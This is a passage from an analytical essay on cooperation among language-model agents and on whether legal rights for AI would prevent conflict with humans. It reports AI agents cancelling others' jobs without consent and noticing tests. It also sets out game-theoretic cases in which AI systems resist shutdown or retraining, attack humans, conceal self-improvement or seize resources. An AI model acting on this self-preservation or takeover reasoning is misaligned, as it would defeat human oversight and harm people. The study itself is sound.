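| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 39.8 |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini mostly stayed out of the richer community and earned less than 40, although a selfish player who thought it through might be expected to join. Llama contributed generously, but not because it had calculated well. One agent wrote that contributing all 20 units would maximize the project's earnings and therefore its own. In a group of seven, each unit contributed returns only 0.23 to the contributor, so the agent would have lost units by contributing unless others rewarded it. The models also punished less than people did. Every model rewarded more often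 than it punished, while people did the reverse.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) gives more direct evidence that reasoning can weaken a habit of cooperation. GPT-4o cooperated in 96 per cent of one-round public goods games, but in only 33 per cent when it reasoned through 15 steps first. The models also played the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other, much like Hume's creatures, can do nothing about it. GPT-4o gave away half in 99 per cent of trials, which can't have been a calculation about what the recipient might do. The reasoning model o1 was less generous, but still gave 42 per cent on average.

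Those models are old now, so most of the six that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *CoopEval* were newer. Told to maximize their own points, all but the oldest, GPT-4o, nearly always defected in one-round dilemmas. When the models could propose contracts, vote on them and sign the winner, they achieved 80 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7 per cent without contracts. They mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs. This looks like a calculated preference for rules, though the players in most of these games were equals.

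### Informal rules among coding agents

In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents made rules that nobody had asked for. Each had to rebuild a program before a deadline, and all needed time on the same machine. In each round they bid credits for a slot, could message one another privately, and voted on the order, with instructions to go mainly by the bids.

The newer and larger models also took turns, repaid concessions and agreed on how to break ties. An agent honouring an earlier deal wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." Claude Opus 5 made or cited rules in 19 per cent of rounds and showed concern for its reputation in 30 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, did neither. Some agents formed coalitions that kept others out of good slots.

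Kumar and colleagues then removed the agents' memory of earlier rounds. With memory, agents running the model GLM-5.3 traded favours in 18 per cent of rounds and formed coalitions in 27 per cent. Without it, they never did either. This result fits both explanations. A calculating agent would behave this way because a good reputation is no use if nobody remembers it, and an agent with a habit of keeping promises can't keep one it has forgotten.

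In another test, one agent started with 1,500 credits and the others with 1,000. The richer GLM-5.3 agent won first place in 45 per cent of rounds while it still had most of its budget, but in only 11 per cent once it had spent two thirds of it. The richer GPT-5.6 Luna agent kept its lead for longer, winning first place in 84 and 53 per cent of rounds at the same stages. The agents' informal rules gave little protection against a rich rival because nothing enforced them. Late in a run, the agents often stopped cooperating and entered bidding wars. Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether the rules made the group better or worse off.

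### One agent for everyone

Instead of leaving agents to make their own rules, users could share a single agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios where users wanted different things from a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. With the computing budget, separate Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent. In large teams, many agents never acted.

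The separate agents could also cancel one another's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Within the same scenario, runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so Opus 5's restraint may have been a habit that reduced the group's results. The scores don't show whether the interfering agents gained anything for their own users.

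A rule built into the software worked better than relying on the agents to be careful. In scenarios with shared food orders and bookings, agents often checked out before they had seen another user's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked an agent from paying until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 per cent of the time with the check, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without it. Written rules against overriding others also helped Claude teams, but the agents kept breaking them.

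The single agent had no user of its own to favour, just as the student who acted as the state in Duffy and Kim's experiment could not rob anyone. Its better results therefore don't show that a strong agent with its own interests would treat everyone as well as this one did.

### Telling habit from calculation

An agent with a calculated preference for rules accepts a rule only if it expects to gain from it, while an agent with a habit of fairness treats others evenly even when it loses by doing so. Both behave the same way when fairness benefits them, so a test to tell them apart has to use situations where the agent would lose by being fair.

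Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance that a repeated prisoner's dilemma would continue for another round, from 0.7 to 0.9, and found that it made little difference. With their payoffs, cooperation can be in an agent's interest once that chance reaches (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 0.5, so both kinds of agent could cooperate at every value tested. Values below 0.5 would be more informative.

For unequal agents, researchers could vary what the stronger one gets without a rule. In the earlier contract example, the strong player got 6 under an equal fine, and either 4 or 8.5 without it. To separate fairness from lack of skill, researchers could also state plainly what each choice would pay:

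| Strong agent | Gets 4 without the rule | Gets 8.5 without the rule | Gets 8.5, and the prompt says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates well | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Calculates badly | May do either | May do either | Refuses |
| Has a habit of fairness | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Raising the payoff from 4 to 8.5 in small steps would also measure how strong the habit is. A purely selfish agent should switch at 6, so one that waits until 7 is giving up 1 to be fair. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a similar switch. Two agents that valued a good almost equally acted alike, even though one could have gained by changing its behaviour, but they switched abruptly to selfish play when the gap was large. If other models behave this way, tests with only slightly unequal players will make them look fairer than they would be toward someone much weaker.

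A model told to be selfish may refuse a fair rule only because it is following instructions, so researchers should repeat the test with a neutral prompt. A model may also behave better if it suspects it is being tested. Hiding the choice inside ordinary work would help, but some GLM-5.3 agents in SCARCE still speculated about what "the graders" wanted while negotiating for machine time.

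## Contract and property rights for AI systems of comparable power

Language models in a laboratory game can rely on a contract because a program enforces it. Outside the laboratory, a company that breaks a promise to an AI system faces no penalty. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this lack of enforcement makes violent conflict more likely, and that people would be safer if capable AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue. Their argument depends only on how such systems would behave in pursuit of their goals, not on whether they are conscious or deserve rights.

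The argument covers AI systems whose goals partly conflict with human goals and which can anticipate what people will do. The systems must also have what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power: some chance of escaping human control, but a serious risk to themselves if they attack. Humans don't need to bargain with a weaker system that they can reliably switch off, and a stronger system might not need to bargain if it could defeat humanity with almost no losses.

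### AI systems as property

Under current law, an AI system is property, and its owner may copy, alter, restrict or delete it. Courts and police will back the owner against anyone who interferes. The system can't make an enforceable contract, and its owner can take anything it earns. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), Salib gave the example of a future model that held cryptocurrency in a wallet. The company that made the model could empty the wallet, he said, because the coins would belong to the company by default.

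Idaho passed a law against legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. In 2025, a US federal appeals court ruled that only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work. In September 2026, the Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel was preparing a bill to confirm that AI can't count as a person or serve as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The worry about liability is reasonable, since a company might give risky work to an AI system with its own legal identity and then blame the system. But a law could give AI systems duties without releasing their makers from their own.

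### Why each side would attack

A company has a strong reason to replace an AI system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent if it can get one with an overlap of 80 per cent. The first system can't pursue its goals after deletion, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people another reason to shut it down. A limited attack would be little use, because if the system killed only the executive who ordered the shutdown, everyone else would turn on it.

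Salib and Goldstein put this into a table, in which a human "attack" includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The humans' payoff comes first:

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans hold back** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if they left each other alone. Repeated dealing doesn't help, just as it wouldn't help Fearon's gunslingers. Threats of legal punishment don't help either. Salib and Goldstein (2024) explain in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* that an AI system that already expects humans to turn it off has nothing more to lose by harming them.

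Salib and Goldstein assume these payoffs and say that only their order matters. They accept that the situation might instead be an assurance game, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. Testing a remedy on the hardest case is sensible, but it doesn't establish that conflict is the default. If a surprise attack brought only 2,500, perhaps because the victim could destroy much of what the attacker wanted, each side would hold back as long as it expected the other to.

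The table also treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay that builds on the model, objects that a real AI system would face particular companies and states with different interests. Salib and Goldstein reply that many copies of one system may act as a single player if they share goals and can coordinate. Their simplification is harder to defend on the human side, because a company keeps most of the benefit of shutting down a system while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. If 20 companies each had a 5 per cent chance of attacking their AI systems, there would be only a 36 per cent chance that all 20 held back. This supports legal rights, since a court can restrain one company but not all of humanity.

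### A right not to be deleted

People who worry that AI systems may suffer often propose protecting them from the worst treatment. Salib and Goldstein consider a right not to be needlessly deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make the system work for them all the time, so it would have to choose between obeying and attacking:

| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans exploit the AI** | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
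| **Humans leave it alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The game's only equilibrium is for humans to exploit the AI and for the AI to obey. The AI gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying, compared with 1,000 from a war. Humans would be in more danger if they treated the AI better, because if they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking.

This peace is also fragile because it depends on how much a one-sided attack would bring. The right transfers to the AI 1,500 of the 5,000 that humans would have got by attacking. The AI needs more than 1,000 or it will attack, and humans need more than 3,000 or they will prefer to leave it alone, so the total must exceed 4,000. If a one-sided attack brings only 3,999, no division works. But this assumes that exploiting an AI produces no more than destroying it would. A system that keeps working might produce much more, so the right could work in more cases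 than Salib and Goldstein suggest.

Their other objection is harder to answer. Humans could otherwise take whatever the AI keeps under this right, so they always have a reason to weaken the right later. An AI that expects them to do so is back in the situation shown in the first table.

### Contracts small enough for a court

The two sides can't solve the problem by signing a promise not to attack. If the AI broke the promise and won, there would be no working court to sue it in, and perhaps nobody left to sue. If humans broke it and won, they would have destroyed the AI that had a claim against them.

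A court can enforce an ordinary sale, because a breach leaves the court and both parties in place. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example, and a judge could order whichever side failed to deliver to do so or pay damages. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs for a single sale:

| | Without an enforceable contract | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 3 each | 3 each |
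| One cheats | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Neither performs | 1 each | 1 each |

Contracts would be useless to an AI system without property rights, since its owner could take whatever it earned. It would also need the right to sue people who damaged it. Otherwise they could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

Filan asked Salib whether reputation could replace courts in enforcing agreements, as it does for most small purchases. Salib agreed that reputation helps a lot, but thought it works best among people who deal with one another often, and that a complex economy of strangers needs courts. Reputation also does little for an AI seller whose owner can legally take the proceeds.

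### How much trade keeps the peace

A single sale is worth only 3 to each side, while a surprise attack is worth 5,000. But the two sides can go on trading, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 sales each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein therefore arrive at a new table:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

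Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which peace and war are both equilibria. Let V be the value of lasting trade to each side and q the chance that the other side will trade rather than attack. Trading is worth qV on average, and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), so trading is better if

q > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

| Value of lasting trade | Sales needed | Trust needed |
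|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 1,667 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 3,000 | 20% |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 9% |

Trade that is only slightly better than a successful attack won't keep the peace between two sides that distrust each other. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be far larger than that, and suggest that the law could also create some of the missing trust. If humans grant rights while they can still dominate AI systems, they give up something valuable, which is better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

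Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more sales were needed. This is true only if both sides are patient enough. With a discount factor of δ per sale, all future trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth 3,000 however long it lasts. What this means in practice depends on how often the two sides trade:

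| One sale every | Least value that a payoff a year away can have, compared with one today |
|---|---|
| Hour | 0.5% |
| Day | 80% |
| Week | 97% |

An AI system that lost its rights would also lose its trade. With one sale a day, even a perfectly patient system would gain by attacking if it saw more than about a 20 per cent chance each year of losing those rights. Rights that the next government might repeal would therefore do little for safety unless the volume of trade were very large.

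Salib and Goldstein also assume that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter how much it has already earned. This matters in their appendix, which uses a three-round version with smaller numbers. Each round of trade is worth 4, so three rounds bring 12, which is more than the 10 from a surprise attack. But an attacker that kept its earnings from the first two rounds would have 18. Without a known last round this problem is less serious, because both sides can always expect more trade. Still, trade makes both sides richer, which may increase what an attacker could seize.

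*From Conflict to Coexistence* changes the payoffs to reflect how much the two sides already depend on each other. With moderate dependence, the AI gets 3,500 from peace but 4,000 from a surprise attack, so both sides still attack. With deep dependence, where the AI needs people to build and maintain its data centres, it gets 4,000 from peace but 3,000 from a surprise attack, which produces an assurance game. These numbers are also invented, but they suggest that some trade may not be enough for peace, and that deep dependence can make peace possible without any change in the law. If that is right, legal rights matter mainly because they allow the two sides to become more dependent on each other.

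Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but none of these groups could expect to gain everything by permanently eliminating the other, which is the temptation in the model.

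### Rights to withhold and duties to impose

Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems several rights that people have. A right to reproduce would let a system copy itself until AI systems far outnumbered humans. A right to self-improvement could quickly make a system much stronger, and a right to privacy would let it develop dangerous abilities unseen. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on voting. Foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts without a vote, and governments seldom tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless.

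Rights would also make it possible to punish AI systems. A system with money and customers can be fined or banned from a line of business, as a dishonest lawyer can lose a licence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. The systems might also have to record how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Because a breach might do no immediate harm, penalties would depend on how much closer it brought the system to overwhelming power.

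*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI system should have inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing resources it needs to exist. It argues that AI systems would keep supporting this arrangement partly because it protected them from one another. That could work if several systems were strong enough to stop any one of them, and willing to act together. But if courts could never take away a system's computing resources, they would lose one of their best ways to punish it.

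### Keeping an off switch

Several prominent people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, fear that AI rights would prevent humans from shutting down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that this problem doesn't arise if AI systems have the kind of legal personhood that corporations have, because a state can dissolve a corporation at its discretion.

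The state's power to dissolve a corporation also makes corporate rights less reassuring to an AI. If the state can use that power at will, the AI may still have reason to fear deletion, and in the model a large enough chance of deletion restores its incentive to attack. Alexander and Simon suggest that when survival is at stake, only rights that a state can't revoke, like those of a human being, may reliably lead to cooperation. They don't propose such rights for current systems. For future systems that qualified, they would allow a switch that suspends the system and saves its weights and state, much as the law allows quarantine or detention before trial.

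*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) similarly notes that people can take an AI system offline without permanent harm. At one sale a day, the system would lose only 90 from a 30-day suspension, compared with the more than 5,000 it would gain from lasting peace. But suspension works only if the system believes that humans will restart it with its goals unchanged, and humans who had just learned that those goals were dangerous would have good reason not to do so.

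Strong rights could also make danger harder to detect. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) warns that testing an AI person's reactions to invented situations might count as a violation of its rights, even if the test were for safety. The narrower set of rights that Salib and Goldstein propose mostly avoids this problem because it includes no general right to privacy.

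### Enriching a future rival

An AI system with these rights could use its earnings to become strong enough to attack humans with little risk to itself. Salib and Goldstein answer that without rights, conflict with a moderately powerful system is practically certain, so rights would at worst delay it. They admit that a later war could be worse for humans, who might have won the earlier one.

Suppose war now is worth 1,000 to humans, as in their table. If humans grant rights instead, they get 5,000 if peace lasts and nothing if the AI grows overwhelmingly strong and attacks. Rights are the better choice if peace has more than a one-in-five chance of lasting. But if humans could probably still shut the system down, so that acting now was worth 3,000, peace would need more than a three-in-five chance. The case for rights is therefore much stronger once humans have lost reliable control.

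Yet Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights before then. They think the risk is small, because people could still control weak systems and would unite to override AI rights after a frightening attack. This may be true, but it weakens another part of their argument, because an AI system can rely less on rights that humans can easily take back.

Humans might also attack first if they expected AI systems to overtake them, as a declining state may attack a rising one. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that trade rights avoid this danger because both sides gain from them. Trade makes waiting more valuable, but it doesn't guarantee the weaker side a share of later gains. They come close to accepting this when they oppose a right to self-improvement because humans who expected AI systems to become dramatically stronger might not keep honouring the systems' other rights.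 Much therefore depends on whether regulators could detect a system that was secretly improving itself.

### What owners would lose

AI companies would have to give up some of what they earn from systems they now own outright. Suppose a company earns 100 a year from an AI system it owns, but would keep only 60 if it had to pay the system for its work. Suppose also that owning the system carries a 1 per cent chance each year of a conflict that would cost the world 10,000, of which the company would bear 100. Granting the system rights would spare the world an expected loss of 100 a year, but it would save the company only 1 and cost it 40. The company would therefore oppose the change even though the world would gain.

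Salib and Goldstein accept that companies are unlikely to give their older, less aligned systems bank accounts unless the law requires it. They also suggest that a willing AI system might be worth more to humans than a coerced one, as Gauthier argued about masters and slaves. In the example, a company that kept 60 per cent of the output would gain from the change only if the system's output rose from 100 a year to more than 165.

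## Whether stronger AI systems would keep laws that protect humans

Contracts and property rights might keep the peace while humans and AI systems can still hurt each other. If AI systems become much stronger, humans will need protection and may have as little power to resist as the weaker creatures Hume imagined. Some writers still expect law to protect humans, because AI systems would need law to deal with one another.

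### Humans as retirees

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have little work to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. He thought humans could live comfortably on what they owned if the robots used the same law with humans as among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights stayed secure.

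Hanson's 2009 post doesn't explain why robots would include humans in their law. Katja Grace, who had doubted his claim, offers two reasons in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone a stronger party tries to dominate. To rob a minority, conspirators would have to win over a majority of the group, measured by power, and anyone they approached might report them. A successful robbery would also set a precedent, so many in the majority would have to worry about being in the next minority to be robbed.

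Suppose an AI system would gain 5 by helping to rob humans and would lose 100 if others later robbed it. It should join only if the precedent raises its own risk of being robbed by less than 5 percentage points.

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks this risk could protect people even if their work were worthless. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth, but he thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he doesn't assume AI systems will want to hire anyone. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says humans could be "pure rentiers", living entirely on income from property.

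In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, proposes giving legal freedoms to AI systems whose goals differ from ours, so that they have less reason to deceive people. He expects such systems to compete with one another rather than unite against humans, and to find trade less wasteful than war, even against a weak opponent. He also argues that human weakness would make an attack easier but less necessary, because AI systems that could easily defeat humans would have little to fear from them. But AI systems could also attack for land and energy, and humans might still threaten them indirectly by building rival systems.

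### Law for AI systems only

AI systems could respect one another's property and still take everything from humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a farmer who takes eggs from a hen. Nobody who sees this concludes that he would rob his neighbours. AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, or jointly build a successor they all trust, and then they wouldn't need to judge one another by how they treated humans.

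Human elites have often kept law among themselves in this way, as white Americans did in the settlement of 1787. Assadi argues that the United States made a damaging mistake when it broke its treaties with the Cherokee and removed them in the 1830s, because other Native American nations then had less reason to trust American offers. But property law continued to protect white Americans. Georgia even distributed Cherokee land to settlers by lottery and gave the winners legal title.

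Grace's argument explains why. If a clear line separates the victims from everyone else, the robbery looks like a special case and sets a weaker precedent. In the example, an AI system that thinks the robbery raises its own risk by 1 percentage point gains 4 on average by joining. If the line is blurred and the system's risk rises by 10 points, the system loses 5 on average.

She therefore thinks humans would be safer among many different kinds of robots and human-robot combinations. Hanson similarly recommends that humans and robots live among each other under the same institutions. Financial ties could help too, since an AI system that had lent money to humans, or held shares in their companies, would lose if others robbed them. If AI systems rob humans for being weak, older and smaller AI systems have reason to worry, but if they rob humans for being human, no AI system does.

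Current law treats people as owners and AI systems as property, which is the kind of distinction Grace warns against. Granting AI systems rights would blur that distinction, though special restrictions on them would preserve part of it.

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI system outgrows everyone else, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they no longer need property law. He doubts that they will coordinate perfectly, because neural networks are hard to inspect and one party could hide a back door in an enforcer they build together. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves without new chips, at 5 to 10 per cent. The history he reviews also suggests that robbery is most likely when a sharply separate and far stronger society arrives suddenly, as the British did in Tasmania.

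### Why a better worker still trades

Trade could give AI systems a more direct reason to protect people. Suppose an AI system is better than a human at both producing designs and inspecting machines:

| | Designs per hour | Inspections per hour | Designs given up for each inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI system** | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| **Human** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The human gives up fewer designs than the AI system does to carry out an inspection, which economists call a comparative advantage. If the AI system gives the human 1 design per inspection, the human can get 2 designs in an hour instead of making 1. The AI system gives away 2 designs but saves 12 minutes, in which it can make 4, for a net gain of 2.

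*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, applies this reasoning to doctors. If the computing power for a medical appointment produces $1,000 of value there but could produce $2,000 in engineering, it makes sense to use it for engineering and leave the appointment to a human doctor, even one who produces only $200 of value. This works as long as the amount of AI depends on a limited resource that humans don't use, such as computing power.

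### When upkeep costs more than work

Humans also need food, land and energy. Suppose the resources needed to support the human for that hour could instead run the AI system for another 15 minutes, which would produce 5 designs. The human's two inspections save the AI system only enough time to produce 4. It would therefore do better to use the resources itself, even if the human worked without pay.

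Property law would stop the AI from taking those resources by force, but it could still outbid the human for them. The human can earn at most 4 designs an hour, but the upkeep costs 5. Smith points out that horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but people found more profitable uses for the land and labour that horses needed. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people differ from horses because they can use new technology and will own AI systems, but grants that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that covers food.

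Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, derives this result from a standard model in which labour L, capital K and land W produce output

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ,

where A is the level of technology and a, b and c add up to 1. The wage is what one more worker adds to output. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.3 and c is 0.2, and that AI workers and machines both multiply a thousandfold on the same land. The wage then changes by a factor of

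1,000^(0.5 − 1 + 0.3) = 1,000^(−0.2) ≈ 0.25.

Wages fall by three quarters unless technology improves about fourfold. Barnett thinks technology may improve fast enough to prevent this for many years, but that progress must eventually slow. He puts the chance that wages fall below human subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about total wages. In his model, people earn at most the value of the computing power that their work saves. Labour's share of income falls toward zero, but total wages are higher than before AI, because workers could otherwise withdraw from the AI economy and produce as they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if land or energy is scarce, since workers who withdrew would have to compete with AI systems for it. He adds that people's combined income from wages and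 land would still rise, because they own the land.

So the economists' reassurance depends on people continuing to own things. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) finds that when AI makes most goods cheap, access to what remains scarce depends on purchasing power and on who already owns it. As land prices rise, a family that owns land may grow rich, while a family with only its labour may be unable to afford food. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to be far better off even if wages collapse, because they also have investment income. But investments are worth something only if AI systems, or whoever controls them, respect the owners' claims.

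Even high wages wouldn't give AI systems much reason to protect workers. In the example, an inspection saves an AI system 2 designs. If many AI systems compete to hire inspectors, they will bid the price up to 2, and humans will receive the whole gain from trade. Restrepo notes that a trading partner with enough resources produces both goods and so sets their relative price. At a price of 2, the AI systems could lose every human inspector and be no worse off. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) reaches a bleaker result for humans with a different model: far more powerful AI agents bring no economic benefit to weaker ones in any equilibrium.

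### Five reasons for restraint

**The threat of war** gives an AI system reason to leave people only as much as it would lose by fighting them. If humans hold resources worth 10 to the system and it would lose 2 in a war, it has no reason to leave them more than 2. To keep more, they would need to be able to damage something it couldn't quickly replace, such as chip factories. A system with copies in many places is harder to threaten because it can survive the loss of a data centre, though every copy still needs chips and power. A fast attack might also leave people no time to respond. Secrecy could cause a war that both sides would rather avoid, because humans who overestimated their own strength might reject the best terms they could get. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that information failures are especially likely between humans and AI, partly because AI capabilities are hard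 to measure.

AI systems would have **a stake in human output** only while people's work is worth more than their upkeep. Physical work may keep people useful for some time, since a system that can design a power station still needs someone to build it. But AI workers can be copied, which makes people easier to replace. A comment on *What about the horses* estimates that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, and a new AI worker about 20 minutes. Faster progress in robotics would shorten the time that AI systems need human physical labor. If a system hid that progress, people might not learn that they had become dispensable until it stopped trading with them.

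**The need to be trusted** gives an AI system a reason to obey laws that protect humans if it needs the trust of parties who care how it treats humans. Human customers and lenders would care, and their trust could matter a great deal while people own much of the economy. Other AI systems would care only if they could learn from a robbery of humans how the robber might treat them. Copying could strengthen this reason, because if one of a model's thousand copies cheats, everyone dealing with the others may trust them less. Speed could weaken it, because a system that can build a good record under a new name in a few days has less to lose from a bad one. A system that can steal secretly would also keep its good reputation.

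**Punishment by others** works only if other AI systems are together stronger than the offender, notice the offence and would rather stop it than share the proceeds. Joshua Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) proves that an AI stronger than every other agent takes all the resources if it can always use more. Grace points out that even without a single dominant system, a few very powerful agents could organize a takeover more easily than millions could. If each approach to a possible ally carries a 1 per cent risk of exposure, a plot that needs 3 allies has a 97 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs 100 has a 37 per cent chance. Copying can make power look more dispersed than it is, since a million copies with the same goals may act as one agent. The enforcers would probably have to be AI systems, because people would react too slowly.

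**Fear of stronger successors** could make a powerful AI system want rules that protect the weak, since it might soon need that protection itself. Suppose it owns 50 units of resources, could take and use up another 10 by robbing humans, and expects a stronger system to follow. Restraint is the better choice if it makes the successor more than 20 percentage points likelier to leave the 50 units alone. But a selfish successor would ignore how its predecessor behaved and keep the rule only if it feared a successor of its own. A system that knew it was the last would have no reason to keep the rule, and the system before it, foreseeing this, would have no reason to either. The same problem undermines cooperation in a repeated game with a known final round.

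Gans argues that an AI system might avoid developing stronger systems because it would face the same difficulty controlling them that humans face with AI. It would have much less to fear if it could copy its own goals into a successor. Faster progress makes protection from successors more urgent, but it also gives a system that expects to fall behind a reason to seize what it can now. Even the apparent leader has some reason to want protection if rivals might be developing stronger systems in secret.

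The last three reasons can still hold when AI systems are far stronger than humans, as long as power stays divided among AI systems with different goals. Even then, these reasons would protect humans only if the AI systems could not easily make an exception for robbing humans.

### Obeying the law for its own sake

Developers could instead try to build AI systems that obey the law even when breaking it would pay. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse illegal orders. It proposes imposing legal duties directly on the agents, without necessarily giving them rights. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Noam Kolt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider research programme, in which AI systems would also learn from the methods lawyers use to interpret unclear rules.

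This approach doesn't require people to agree on a complete set of values before training a system. Laws already exist, cover many situations, and come from institutions that people can petition or vote to change. An AI system that can read a statute can also apply rules that would be hard to write as computer code.

However, a system may understand the law without caring about it. A critic of an older proposal, *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI*, makes this objection and adds that laws aren't always humane or just. A reader of Hanson's 2009 post asked why developers who could make robots value obedience to law wouldn't also give them other good values. Law may be an easier training target because it is public and specific, but developers would still have to make the training work. Good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence about a system that has never been strong enough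 to get away with breaking the law.

A group of AI systems that enforced the law on principle might still make robbery unprofitable for selfish systems, if the group were strong enough. In Gürerk's experiment, a minority of willing punishers similarly made cooperation profitable. The law-enforcing systems would protect humans only as long as the law did, so humans would also need to keep some control over changes to the law.

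### Losing leverage without an attack

People could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever attacked anyone or broke a law. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary incentives could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state. These institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI systems take over those roles, companies and governments lose a reason to respond to people, and those that keep relying on humans may fall behind their rivals.

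Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from human workers and 20% from AI companies. A general strike would cost it most of its income. If the shares were reversed, it would have more to fear from the companies leaving. It would depend less on human workers, much as a ruler who can live off a mine depends less on farmers.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) described an early version of this danger, in which autonomous companies trade mostly with one another and most people have too little economic power to bid for humanity's survival. People would then depend on those companies to provide something like welfare and environmental protection for reasons unrelated to what people produce. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), landowners cover farmland with solar panels because machines pay more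 for the land than farming earns. Most people eventually starve, even though every land sale could be legal.

Critics doubt the process would run so smoothly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Mass unemployment or unrest could lead governments to restrict AI, or could cut off the investment that pays for it. Smith also expects most governments to tax AI's owners or limit AI's energy use rather than let people starve, and recommends laws to keep data centres from using too much land and energy.

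These are good reasons to doubt that the decline is inevitable, but they assume that governments will still answer to people when the crisis comes. A government has a selfish reason to listen to people while it needs them as workers and soldiers, but it loses that reason once AI systems can replace them. Limits on land and energy use would be easiest to pass before then, though their benefits might still seem remote. Afterwards, people would need those same systems to enforce the limits.
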